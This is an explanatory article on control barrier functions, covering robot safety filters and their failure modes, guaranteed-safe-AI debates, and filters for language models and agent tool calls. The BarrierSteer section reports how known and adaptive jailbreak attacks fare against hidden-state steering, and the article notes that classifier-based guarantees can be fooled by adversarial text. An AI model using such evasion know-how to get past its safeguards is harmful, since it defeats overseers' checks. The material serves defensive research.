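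*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) uses a limit on the model's error in predicting h as a margin ρ. The model adds 32 computed quantities to the state so that a linear rule can approximately predict the next step. The filter requires the predicted next h to be at least (1 − γ)h + ρ, where h is the current value. If the model overestimates the next h by no more than ρ, the true next h is at least (1 − γ)h, which satisfies the ordinary stepwise condition.

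The 95% applies to one step and one barrier function. For a whole run, Kushwaha and Biron add up the chances of failure at all steps. Limiting the total to 2% over 1,000 steps with two barrier functions requires each check to fail with a probability of at most 0.00001. Two thousand past errors are too few to support a probability that small, so the method sets ρ to infinity, and no input can meet the condition. The method would need about 100,000 past errors.

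Exchangeability is also doubtful here, because Kushwaha and Biron collected their data with random or simple controllers, while the trained controller takes the robot into other states. They write that the assumption generally fails during learning, and that engineers should treat ρ as an empirical estimate and monitor its accuracy.

In the simulations, ρ was the 95th percentile of the past errors, and each controller was trained three times. The table gives the average share of time steps at which the robot broke its safety rule.

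| Task | Margin ρ | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole, following a path | 0.0009 | 35.0% | 0% |
| Quadrotor, following a path | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| Two-legged walker, speed limit | 0.698 | 77.8% | 37.0% |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah), speed limit | 1.782 | 97.9% | 82.8% |

The filter worked well where the model was accurate. The speed of a running robot changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground, and the linear rule predicts this badly. The resulting margins were often impossible to meet, so the filter used slack, which removed the guarantee at those steps. A method with no filter, which adjusts a penalty for violations during training, did much better on the walker, with violations at 3.3% of steps.

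Zhou and colleagues avoid the exchangeability assumption by adjusting the interval as the robot moves. They widen it after an error falls outside and narrow it slightly after an error falls inside. Over a long run, the share of errors that fall inside the interval approaches at least the chosen level, such as 95%, even if the noise changes. This is weaker than a 95% guarantee at each step. In 1,000 steps, about 50 errors may fall outside their intervals, and all of them could occur while the robot is passing an obstacle.

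Their simulations covered three kinds of noise, with 100 runs for each setting. A wheeled robot always reached its goal safely with the intervals and never without them. A quadrotor always succeeded with them and succeeded in 40% to 45% of runs without them. A hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

### Training against an adversary

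Oh and colleagues assume that the disturbance stays within a known limit and train a filter against the worst case. They define V(x) as the lowest safety margin reached from state x when the best controller faces the worst permitted disturbances. They prove that V is a valid discrete-time control barrier function for the largest set in which a controller can keep the system safe under these disturbances. The best controller can keep V from falling at all, so there is always an input that satisfies the stepwise condition.

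Computing V exactly is impossible for a robot with many state variables, so reinforcement learning is used to approximate it. One network is trained to control the robot so that the margin stays high, a second to choose disturbances that lower the margin, and a third to estimate V. The filter then checks each input against the disturbance that the second network would choose.

The theorem holds with certainty for the exact V and every disturbance within the limit. For the networks, Oh and colleagues prove only that an input that passes the check against the adversary's strategy also passes against similar strategies, provided the adversary's strategy is the worst of them. A very different strategy could still defeat the filter, and the network's estimate of V may be wrong. They therefore recommend verifying the filter after training, for example with conformal prediction or fast simulation.

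In tests on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, a trained adversary could push the robot anywhere on its torso with up to 50 newtons. The robot remained safe in all 50 trials with the filter, in 38% of trials with a filter that switches to a fallback at the last moment, and in 16% without a filter. All the pushes came from this adversary, so the trials don't show how the robot would fare against a stronger adversary.

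### Where the bound comes from

Each of these guarantees needs a limit on the error, such as a maximum road slope, radar error or pushing force. If the noise has no maximum, engineers need to know how it affects h on average. Conformal methods derive a limit from past errors, but they either need an assumption about how future errors relate to past ones or guarantee only a long-run average.

None of this follows from h or the barrier condition, so engineers have to get it from measurements, sensor specifications or knowledge of where the machine will operate. Oh and colleagues treat the limit on disturbances as part of the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which a system is meant to work safely. If the car with γ = 0.1 meets a 3% slope instead of the 1% its engineers allowed for, it can end up about 5 metres too close to the vehicle ahead, even though the proof for 1% is correct.

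## What can go wrong while the system stays in its safe set?

If h is valid, the model is exact and the sensors make no errors, the invariance theorem guarantees that the system never leaves the set h ≥ 0. But a robot can stay in this set while standing still forever or running into something that h leaves out.

### A robot that halts in front of an obstacle

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) show in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that programs like the cruise controller's, where only the goal has slack, can create stable resting points at the boundary of the safe set. A robot that comes near such a point moves towards it and returns after a small push.

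The paper's example is a robot in a plane with x' = u. Its goal is the origin, and it must stay out of a circle of radius 1.5 around the point (0, 3). The goal function is V = 3x₁² + ½x₂², which weights sideways distance six times as heavily as vertical distance. The version here keeps the arithmetic short by having a controller propose the input that lowers V fastest, u_des = (−6x₁, −x₂), which the one-constraint filter then corrects. Its resting points on the circle are the same as in the program with slack.

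A robot that starts above the obstacle moves quickly to the vertical axis and then down it, towards the top of the circle at (0, 4.5). At that point, the controller's input is (0, −4.5), which points straight into the obstacle. The function h = ½(‖x − (0, 3)‖² − 1.5²) is zero there and L_g h is (0, 1.5), so m = −6.75. The filter therefore adds (0, 4.5), which cancels the controller's input, and the robot stands still.

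The correction points directly away from the obstacle, so it removes the part of the proposed input that leads into the obstacle and keeps any sideways part. At the top of the circle, the proposed input has no sideways part.

Suppose a push moves the robot along the edge to (0.3, 4.47). The controller proposes (−1.8, −4.47) and the filter adds (0.95, 4.64), giving (−0.85, 0.17), which takes the robot back to the top. Going around the obstacle would require V to rise first, because the heavily weighted sideways distance would add more to V than the loss of height would subtract. If V weighted both directions equally, the controller would propose (−0.3, −4.47), and the filtered input would be (0.59, −0.12). The robot would then slide off the top and around the obstacle. The robot gets stuck at the top whenever the sideways weight is more than three times the vertical one.

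With the original weights, the circle has two more resting points, at (±1.37, 3.6), both unstable. A robot on the edge between them slides up to the top. Reis and colleagues simulated a robot starting at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, and it never reached its goal either.

Changing α doesn't help, because α(h) is zero at the boundary for every choice of α. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that describing the same safe set with a different h also leaves the resting points unchanged. They add that if the obstacle is bounded, no safe controller can bring the robot to its goal from every starting point. Roughly, the robot passes the obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, so if the controller's output varies smoothly, there must be a starting point in between from which the robot passes on neither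 side. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that the best possible result is a single unstable resting point, which a robot leaves at the slightest disturbance.

A robot can get trapped even when no obstacle lies between it and its goal. In another example by Mestres and colleagues, the safe set is a disc of radius √10 around (0, 2), and the goal is at the origin, inside the disc, so a straight path to it would always be safe. But the controller steers the robot outward before turning it back, and at the boundary point (3, 3) its input is (9, 3), which points directly out of the disc. The filter cancels this input, and the robot stays there.

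In three dimensions, a filtered robot can also circle forever. Mestres and colleagues take a controller that spirals in toward its goal and place a spherical obstacle of radius 1 with its centre 2 units from that goal. From some starting points, the filtered robot keeps following a circle on the far side of the sphere, with h = 0 throughout. In the plane, a steep enough linear α prevents such loops.

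Slack can keep a system from its goal even where no barrier is active. For example, a controller for x' = x + u with its goal at zero might minimise u² + kδ² subject to V' ≤ −2V + δ, where V = ½x² and δ is the slack. With k = 1, the system settles at a distance of 1 from the goal, because pushing harder would raise u² by more than it would lower kδ². With k = 100, it settles at 0.1. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all possible resting points of programs with a goal condition and a barrier condition, and proposes a modified program.

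### Removing the traps

Reis and colleagues rotate the goal function V around the origin while the robot moves. The program computes the rotation speed together with u. The robot can come to rest on the edge only where the gradients of V and h line up, so an additional barrier condition keeps them from lining up near the obstacle. With this change, every robot reached the goal in simulations from the same starting points.

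This remedy adds a virtual state, a hard constraint and several parameters to tune. The proof also requires that h be convex and that the matrix g have full rank, as when a robot can push itself in every direction. It rules out resting points on the boundary but doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches its goal.

Chen and colleagues change the controller instead. In the example above, lowering the sideways weight from 6 to anything below 3 removes the trap. Their method finds such changes automatically for linear systems. It simulates the filtered system from many starting points and adjusts the controller, the slope of α and the program's weights so that the runs end closer to the goal. It removed stable traps in their obstacle-avoidance tests, but a good average over simulated runs doesn't prove that none remain. Mestres and colleagues construct a hook-shaped obstacle and a one-input system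 for which every stabilising linear controller leaves a trap, though a nonlinear one might avoid it.

Several robots can block each other. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines deadlock as a state in which every robot has zero speed and zero input before any of them has cleared the unsafe region. Two robots that stop face to face in a corridor satisfy their barrier conditions indefinitely. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026), a planner for groups of robots, therefore adds barrier functions that require progress towards intermediate points. Engineers still have no general way to predict such behaviour. According to *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026), it is still hard to determine whether a filtered system is stable, stays bounded or has unwanted resting points.

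### Two rules with no common solution

A robot drives between two cars and must stay at least 10 metres from each. It can set its speed u directly to anything from 0 to 30 m/s. The car in front drives at 8 m/s and the one behind at 10 m/s. Let h₁ and h₂ be the distances to the front and rear cars, minus 10 metres. With α(h) = h, the barrier conditions are

u ≤ 8 + h₁
u ≥ 10 − h₂

Each function is valid by itself, since u = 0 always satisfies the first condition and u = 10 the second. But when both distances have shrunk to 10.5 metres, the front car requires u ≤ 8.5 and the rear car requires u ≥ 9.5. The program has a solution only when h₁ + h₂ is at least 2. This sum falls by 2 every second, so the program fails one second before the space between the cars becomes too short to satisfy both rules.

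The cars make the conflict in this example unavoidable, but conflicts can also arise because the machine is too weak to meet several demands at once. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, simulate a drone that must stay within 500 metres of two radio stations, which are 200 metres apart. It flies away from both at about 20 m/s and can accelerate by at most 2 m/s² along each axis. After one half-second step under an ordinary filter, each range limit requires an acceleration of 2.14 m/s² towards its station. Braking straight back gives only 1.95 m/s² towards each. The drone could add the missing 0.19 m/s² towards one station by also accelerating sideways, but that would reduce its acceleration towards the other.

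This test covers only one step and doesn't show that the drone could have stayed in range. At that speed it needs more than 100 metres to stop and has only about 50. In a longer simulation, four drones had to keep their distance from each other and stay in radio contact while one of them flew to a ship. With the ordinary filter, the program no longer had a solution after about 32 seconds in all 20 runs of the difficult version. Yang and He's controller compares nine possible commands and predicts how much room the constraints will leave one step after each. Among the commands that leave enough room, it picks the one closest to the original command. It intervened one to two seconds before the ordinary filter failed, and completed all 20 runs. The runs differed only slightly in their starting states, so they are evidence about only one scenario.

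Engineers have several ways to deal with conflicting rules, and some of these give up part of the guarantee:

- **Priorities.** The robot between the cars can keep the front rule as a hard constraint and let the rear rule give way. It then drives at 8.5 m/s. The guarantee for the front car survives, because h₁ is valid by itself, but the rear car soon comes too close.
- **Slack on every rule.** With equal and heavy penalties, the robot drives at 9 m/s and breaks both rules after half a second. The program always has an answer, but neither rule has a guarantee any more.
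- **A proof of compatibility.** *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that a solution always exists if the rules set upper and lower limits on quantities that the inputs can steer independently. This keeps the full guarantee, but the result allows inputs of any size.
- **Looking ahead.** A controller can require the barrier condition over several predicted steps and avoid states where the rules conflict. The constraints stay hard, but the program may still lose its solution beyond the last predicted step. Predictive safety filters close this gap by requiring each plan to end in a set where a known backup controller is safe.

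Looking ahead requires a model and a larger optimisation at each step. In *BarrierFormer*, Chauhan and Garg (2026) avoid both at run time by training a neural network to imitate a planner that enforces the barrier condition over several steps. The trained network runs without a filter, so its safety depends on training and tests. Chauhan and Garg look ahead because a one-step condition can lead to states with no permitted input. This problem arises only when a candidate barrier function has not been proved valid or when several barrier functions are enforced at once.

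### Hazards that h leaves out

The cruise controller's h depends only on the distance to the car ahead and the controlled car's speed. A pedestrian who steps into the road changes neither, so h can stay positive while the car hits the pedestrian. The filter may even contribute to a crash. If it brakes hard for the car in front while a lorry follows closely, the lorry can hit the controlled car from behind while h rises. Engineers can add a barrier function for each hazard they think of, but then they also have to show that the functions are compatible.

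The same difficulty is central to a wider dispute about proofs of AI safety. *Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals in which an AI system's outputs must pass a formal check before they take effect. A world model predicts what an output would do, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves either that the predicted outcome meets the specification or that the probability of it failing to do so is below some bound. A barrier-function filter has the same structure on a small scale, with the dynamics as the world model and h as the specification.

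Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that such proofs concern simplified models, not the world. For example, engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson also argues that nobody can collect complete data about the initial state of a complex system, or be certain that a physical machine matches the one in the proof.

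Nora Ammann accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the guarantees are about a model, but says the model only has to be correct, not exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the exact temperature. If the model's limits include everything that can happen in the world, a proof for the model also holds for the world. A monitor can compare measurements with predictions and switch to a cautious backup if they disagree. Ammann also argues that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions, and that this one states them openly. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of two of the disputed papers, adds in a comment that every engineering discipline uses simplified models. For example, chip designers follow design rules that give strong guarantees about how their chips behave. A sceptic replies in another comment that monitoring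 would be pointless if there were a real guarantee, and dismisses the idea that anyone will find limits that are both correct and useful.

For the motion of a car, the defenders' argument is convincing. Engineers can measure braking and slopes. The previous section's margin for a 1% slope is a limit of the kind Ammann describes, and it covers every slope up to 1%, so engineers don't need to know the actual slope. The proof doesn't need complete initial data either, only a state with h ≥ 0 after an allowance for sensor error. But the sceptic is right that this guarantee is weaker than the word suggests, because it depends on a condition that can fail. Monitoring therefore makes sense too. A monitor can detect when the car gains speed faster than a 1% slope could cause, though the backup needs enough distance left to act.

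Dickson's objection is much stronger for hazards that the model omits. A limit on the error in D or v doesn't cover a pedestrian, and a monitor that compares only these quantities with their predicted values wouldn't detect one. Designers can add pedestrians to the model, but a limit that covers everything they might do would force the car to drive slowly. If someone could step out 2 metres ahead at any moment, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² could never drive faster than about 20 km/h, even with no reaction time. Designers therefore have to assume that some events won't happen, and the proof can't show whether those assumptions are sound.

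Stating the specification openly helps here, as Ammann says, because other people can inspect it and point out what is missing. Anyone can see that D − 1.8v has no term for pedestrians, but omissions are much harder to spot when a neural network is trained to compute h.

Ammann recommends the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but considers it unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. The sceptic objects that advocates call guarantees important for advanced AI in general, but argue that they are feasible by pointing to such well-understood fields. The record of barrier functions comes from cars, aircraft and robots, whose relevant states engineers can list and measure. It is weak evidence for settings where nobody can write such a list.

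## Can barrier functions be used with language models?

Researchers have combined barrier functions with language models in two ways. Some let a language model direct a robot and filter the robot's motor commands, so h still depends on positions and speeds. Others treat the model's text as a trajectory and try to keep it inside a safe set. The invariance proof applies to robots almost unchanged. It can also hold for text, but it proves much less there.

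### A language model that directs a robot

*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model plans tasks for several robots and another checks the plan for hazards. A program translates each step into a goal, such as a position for the gripper. An ordinary controller issues commands to reach the goal, and a CBF-QP corrects them.

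The proof still holds because the plan affects only the desired input u_des, which doesn't appear in the barrier condition. A bad plan may lead to large corrections, but it can't change which inputs are permitted. A new order may change u_des abruptly, but the robot is in its safe set at that moment, so the proof can start again from there.

A language model takes seconds or minutes to answer, far too long for a control loop that runs every few milliseconds. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, therefore recommend using it as a slow supervisor above a fast controller with proven properties. They treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance of limited size. Engineers need that limit to show that the robot stays near its goal, but they don't need it to show invariance, as long as the model can't change h or the filter's settings.

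In Khan and colleagues' system, however, the language models also write constraints, which a parser turns into barrier functions. If the models omit a rule, the filter doesn't enforce it. Some constraints apply only during certain steps of the plan, which can break the proof's first hypothesis, that the robot starts inside the safe set. For example, if a rule to stay 1 metre from people takes effect while the robot is half a metre from someone, the robot starts outside its new safe set. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a similar system for navigation, in which a language model translates spoken safety rules into constraints for a filter.

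### Tests with robot arms

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motion commands without a separate planner. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a barrier-function filter called AEGIS to such a model. Before the arm moves, another model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way. Software locates the obstacle with depth cameras and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. The function h measures the gap between this ellipsoid and one around the gripper, and a quadratic program corrects each command.

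Hu and colleagues tested the filter in 1,600 simulated episodes, in which an arm had to move household objects without touching an obstacle. When the arm could move its gripper but not rotate it, the filter raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9%. With rotation, the share rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. The arm also completed more tasks with the filter, partly because it knocked obstacles into its way less often. But in the longest tasks with rotation, the filter lowered its success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. They observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, where the model behaves erratically.

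The theorem rules out collisions between the gripper and the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. In practice, the software sometimes picked the wrong obstacle or underestimated its size. Before fitting the ellipsoid, it discards the 20% of measured points furthest from their centre, which removes stray measurements but may also remove part of the obstacle. The filter covers only the gripper, so other parts of the arm could still collide. The simulation also uses a driftless model, which avoids the problem of braking distances.

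In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) extended the filter to the wrist and forearm and had it track moving obstacles. Across six simulated conditions, the collision rate fell from 65.6% to 27.3%. A real arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Agarwal calls this reduction an empirical result because the proof assumes a stationary obstacle, exact measurements and an optimization problem that always has a solution. When the problem has no solution, the filter lets the original command through.

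*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies barrier constraints while the model is still generating its motion. The method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes on the same set of tasks, more than a filter that corrects one action at a time did.

### A safe movement can carry out a wrong order

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe a care robot that must visit three residents before 15:00 without disturbing anyone's rest. If its language model plans a visit during a rest period, the robot can enter the room slowly, touch nothing and satisfy every barrier condition while disobeying its instructions, because a barrier function checks only the motion. Bensalem and colleagues argue that the system needs separate checks of the plan,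 the surroundings and the motion, because the information for each becomes available at a different time.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives an example in which the order is sensible but the robot's map is out of date. A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 metres to stop, including reaction time and a margin. If a pallet hides part of the aisle, the robot may have only 0.8 metres of reliably clear space. A controller that relies on the old map will still accept the command. As Or points out, a barrier function doesn't establish whether the state estimate is valid or whether site rules permit the action.

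Developers can also check commands before they reach the robot. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a gate that rejects unsafe or defective commands, then checks the plans for the commands it accepts.

### Filtering the next word

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) treats this as a system that moves in steps. The state is the text so far, the input is the next token, and the dynamics append the token to the text. The function h comes from a classifier, a smaller language model that scores how positive, neutral and negative a text is. h equals the positive score minus the larger of the other two, so the safe set contains the texts that the classifier rates as positive.

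For each new token, the filter works as follows:

1. The language model assigns a probability to every possible token.
2. Starting with the most probable token, the filter appends each one to the text and computes h for the result.
3. It keeps the token if h is at least a fixed share r of its current value. This is the stepwise barrier condition, with r = 1 − γ.
4. Once it has found 30 permitted tokens, it sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
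5. It draws the next token from these probabilities.

Rescaling takes the place of the quadratic program. Without the 30-token cap, it gives the permitted distribution closest to the original by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The induction from the discrete-time section applies here without modelling error, because the filter can compute exactly what the text will be after each token. But the proof also requires a permitted token at every step, and the algorithm doesn't ensure that one exists.

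Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on Meta's Llama 3 8B language model with 50 openings from Reddit posts. They chose openings that the classifier rated as positive, but whose continuations by the unfiltered model it did not rate as positive. Another language model then scored the results.

| Share r of h to keep | Positiveness | Naturalness | Tokens rejected per text | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
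| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.114 |
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 | 0.141 |
| 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 | 0.137 |
| 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 10,500 | 0.548 |

With r = 0, the filter only blocks tokens that would make h negative, which any classifier can do without barrier theory. Raising r to 0.8 barely changed the positiveness score, so these results give little reason to think that limiting how much h can fall helps. With r = 1, the filter never lets h fall, and one text broke down into a string of cheerful hashtags.

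The classifier learned from complete texts, but the filter applies it to unfinished ones. The classifier may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a", and the filter can block a sentence that starts with criticism and ends with praise. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore tried a version that adds three tokens at a time and checks h only after the third. All of its texts ended up positive. Another method picks the best of several three-token candidates, even if none of them passes the check. It produced 30% non-positive texts when choosing between two candidates, but none when choosing among five.

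### Steering a token inside the network

*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) applies barrier functions to the computation that produces each token. A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vectors, partly by mixing in information from other tokens. The last token's final vector determines the next token.

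This approach treats depth in the stack of layers as time. The state is the set of all token vectors, and the dynamics are a continuous approximation of the layers' effect on them. The input is a change to the first token's vector, which the controller can steer freely. If a toxicity classifier scores the last token's vector, h is a chosen threshold minus that score.

The first token affects the last one only through the layers, so the input doesn't appear in h'. The relative degree is two, as for the body in front of a wall, and Silvestre and colleagues use the same kind of chain as Xiao and Belta. They leave the design of the controller open, but their conditions imply this procedure:

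1. Read the token vectors at the current depth and compute h and ψ = h' + α(h).
2. Among the changes to the first token that satisfy ψ' ≥ −α₁(ψ), where α₁ is another class K function, choose the one closest to the desired change.
3. Apply it, move deeper into the stack and repeat until the last layer.
4. Choose the next word from the last token's vector, append it to the text and start again at the first layer.

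The function h is provably a valid second-order barrier function under two main conditions. The toxicity score must have a nonzero slope wherever the filter may need to change the score, and steering the first token must be able to move the last token's vector in every direction. At any given state, the second condition holds for almost every choice of the network's attention weights.

The theorem requires so little of h because it puts no limit on the input. With unlimited force, a car could also satisfy the barrier condition for almost any h. The conditions concern only the slope of the score, so the theorem would also hold for a score unrelated to toxicity. Silvestre and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how the method would affect real text.

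### Adding a safety margin

Under this barrier condition, the toxicity score can come arbitrarily close to the threshold, where a small error may push it over. In October 2026, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, changed the condition to keep h above a margin ε. The state, the input and the dynamics are the same as in Silvestre and colleagues' model. They add a *barrier Lyapunov function*, which grows to infinity as h falls towards ε:

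V = log(h / (h − ε))

The filter also has a target h_c, which is larger than ε. Whenever h is below the target, V must shrink towards its value at h_c, so h must rise. With the paper's settings (ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and a decay rate of 2), h must rise at a rate of at least 0.115 when it equals 0.2. An ordinary barrier condition with α(h) = h would let h fall at a rate of up to 0.2 at that point.

Before using the filter, engineers must verify that the first token has enough influence over the last one throughout the region where the guarantee should apply. "Almost every choice of weights" isn't enough here, because the exceptions may differ from state to state. The filter then works in these steps:

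1. Check that the prompt starts with h above ε and that h is changing at an acceptable rate.
2. At each depth, calculate how fast ψ must change for h to meet its required rate.
3. If the desired change to the first token is insufficient, correct it with the closed-form solution for one constraint.
4. Apply the result and move to the next depth.

In continuous time, h then stays at or above the lower of its starting value and h_c, as long as the state remains in the verified region.

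Singh and colleagues simulated a network with two tokens, each represented by a point on a circle. In 150 runs without disturbances, h never became negative under either their filter or the ordinary one. The median of its lowest value in each run was 0.340 with their filter and 0.080 with the ordinary one. But with their filter, h fell below the margin in 1.3% of runs, which the theorem rules out in continuous time. They suspect the simulation's finite time steps caused this. Their filter also used about 56 times as much control effort as the ordinary one. When an adversary disturbed the input by up to 0.1, h became negative in 18% of runs with their filter and 55% with the ordinary one.

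The model omits several features of real language models, such as separate layers and the random choice of words. Singh and colleagues claim nothing about the safety of deployed models.

### Steering hidden states with BarrierSteer

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called BarrierSteer on real language models. The state z is the model's *hidden state*, the vector it computes at layer 20 for the latest token. The input u is the change in this vector from one token to the next. Under the assumed dynamics, z' = u, the filter can move the hidden state in any direction.

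Tran and colleagues trained neural networks to serve as the barrier function h. They used hidden states from safe and unsafe answers, so that the networks' output is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. Every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, including harmless opening words.

For each token, the filter takes these steps:

1. It reads the hidden state at layer 20.
2. It evaluates the barrier functions and combines them into one smooth function B, which is never larger than the smallest of them.
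3. If B signals a violation, the filter takes the change since the previous token as the desired input and finds the closest u that satisfies ∇B·u + αB ≥ 0, where ∇B is the gradient of B.
4. It replaces the hidden state with the previous one plus u, and the remaining layers compute the next token from the result.

The equation z' = u describes the correction but doesn't predict the next hidden state, which depends on the token the model samples. The theorem therefore covers one step at a time and assumes that the approximation is good near the current state.

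Even in this simplified model, a hidden state outside the safe set may take a long time to return. In the main experiments α was 0.01, so B had to recover only about 1% of its shortfall per token. At that rate, halving the shortfall takes 69 tokens.

### A guarantee about a classifier's score

All these methods for text aim to keep h, the output of a classifier, from becoming negative. If the classifier gives a harmful text a nonnegative score, that text is in the safe set, and the model can write it without violating the guarantee.

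Barrier functions learned for robots can also be wrong, but engineers can check them against measured distances and speeds. Singh and colleagues show how a margin could allow for a classifier's error. If the filter uses an approximate classifier that is never off by more than 0.04, a margin of 0.1 still leaves 0.06. But their limit is on the difference between two classifiers. A guarantee of harmless text would need a limit on the difference between a classifier's score and actual harm, including for texts that an attacker has designed to fool the classifier, and none of these papers provides one.

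Tran and colleagues state that BarrierSteer gives no strict worst-case guarantee for generated text, because its guarantees apply to hidden states rather than text and depend on whether the learned functions capture the intended safety property. Miyaoka and Inoue's filter scores the text directly, but it still depends on the classifier.

### Measured benefits and costs

Tran and colleagues used 320 harmful requests for training and 80 others for testing. They attacked four models with nine known types of attack, which they had also used in training, and then with an *adaptive attack*, which was not used in training and optimises its prompts against the defended model. A separate classifier decided whether the answers were harmful. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without BarrierSteer, then with it.

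| Model | Known attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

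BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the known attacks, usually with a small loss in quality. The exception was Qwen2, which solved only about half as many maths problems with steering as without it. The loss was just as large at a tenth of the steering strength, and three other steering methods caused a similar loss, so overly strong corrections probably weren't the cause.

The adaptive attacks are the better test of a guarantee, because a real attacker can also adjust to the defence. More than half of them still succeeded against Gemma, although the success rate varied widely between training runs.

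Stronger steering blocks more adaptive attacks but makes the model less useful. When Tran and colleagues raised α from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2, the success rate of these attacks fell from 24.8% to 2.7%. At the higher setting, the model refused 76.9% of harmless requests, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

Some simpler defences did about as well as BarrierSteer or better against adaptive attacks, but they made the models less useful. Adding a safety reminder to Llama2's prompt cut the attacks' success rate to 2.0%, close to BarrierSteer's 1.6%, but Llama2 then refused 68.0% of harmless requests and solved only 9.6% of the maths problems. Removing a fixed direction from Gemma's hidden states cut the success rate to 32.0%, well below BarrierSteer's 53.0%, but the share of maths problems solved fell to 49.5%. BarrierSteer's advantage over these defences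 is therefore mainly that it preserves more of the model's usefulness, which the measurements support but the theorem does not guarantee.

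## How have developers put barrier functions around tool calls?

A tool call is easier to check than free text, because a gate can read the amount of a payment or count emails without a classifier. In three small projects, ClampAI, Numerail and AIOSS, developers have built or proposed gates that borrow from control theory. Each project is presented by a single author and is interesting for its design, not for any record of use.

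### Actions described as data

ClampAI is a Python library that Ambar, a developer at the National University of Singapore, published in 2026, originally as ConstrAI. It keeps a table of named values, such as the number of emails sent, and treats it as the state. Developers describe each action by its cost and its *effects* on the table. For example, the action "process a batch" adds 5 to the number of records processed, subtracts 5 from the length of the queue, and costs 2 units of budget.

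Because the effects are data and not program code, the library can work out their result without running the action. When the language model proposes an action, the library's central component, the kernel, takes these steps:

1. It checks that the cost fits within the remaining budget and that the agent has not reached its step limit.
2. It applies the declared effects to a copy of the table.
3. It tests the copy against the *invariants*, which are rules such as "at most 100 emails sent" that a table either satisfies or breaks.
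4. If every rule holds, it replaces the table with the copy and charges the cost. Otherwise it rejects the action and changes nothing.

The kernel ignores any reasons the model gives for an action. A developer can set a time limit for testing a rule, and the kernel counts the rule as broken if the test takes longer.

### The induction proof for a table

Ambar makes eight claims about the kernel, T1 to T8. T3 is that every invariant holds in every state the kernel allows. The proof is the induction for discrete-time barrier functions with γ = 1, where h is 0 when the table satisfies all the rules and −1 when it doesn't. The induction allows h to jump between these two values.

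- Base case: the agent's main loop tests the starting table and stops with an error if it breaks a rule, so h is 0 at the start.
- Inductive step: if the kernel accepts an action, the new table has just passed the test. If the kernel rejects it, the table stays as it was, and h was already 0.

Two conditions that are hard to meet for machines hold automatically here. The kernel predicts the next table exactly because it computes that table itself. A permitted action always exists because an agent can do nothing and leave the table unchanged. The invariance result in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) requires that such an action exist.

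The proof of T3 covers only invariants that the kernel enforces by blocking actions. Developers can instead mark an invariant as "monitoring", in which case the kernel logs a violation but lets the action through.

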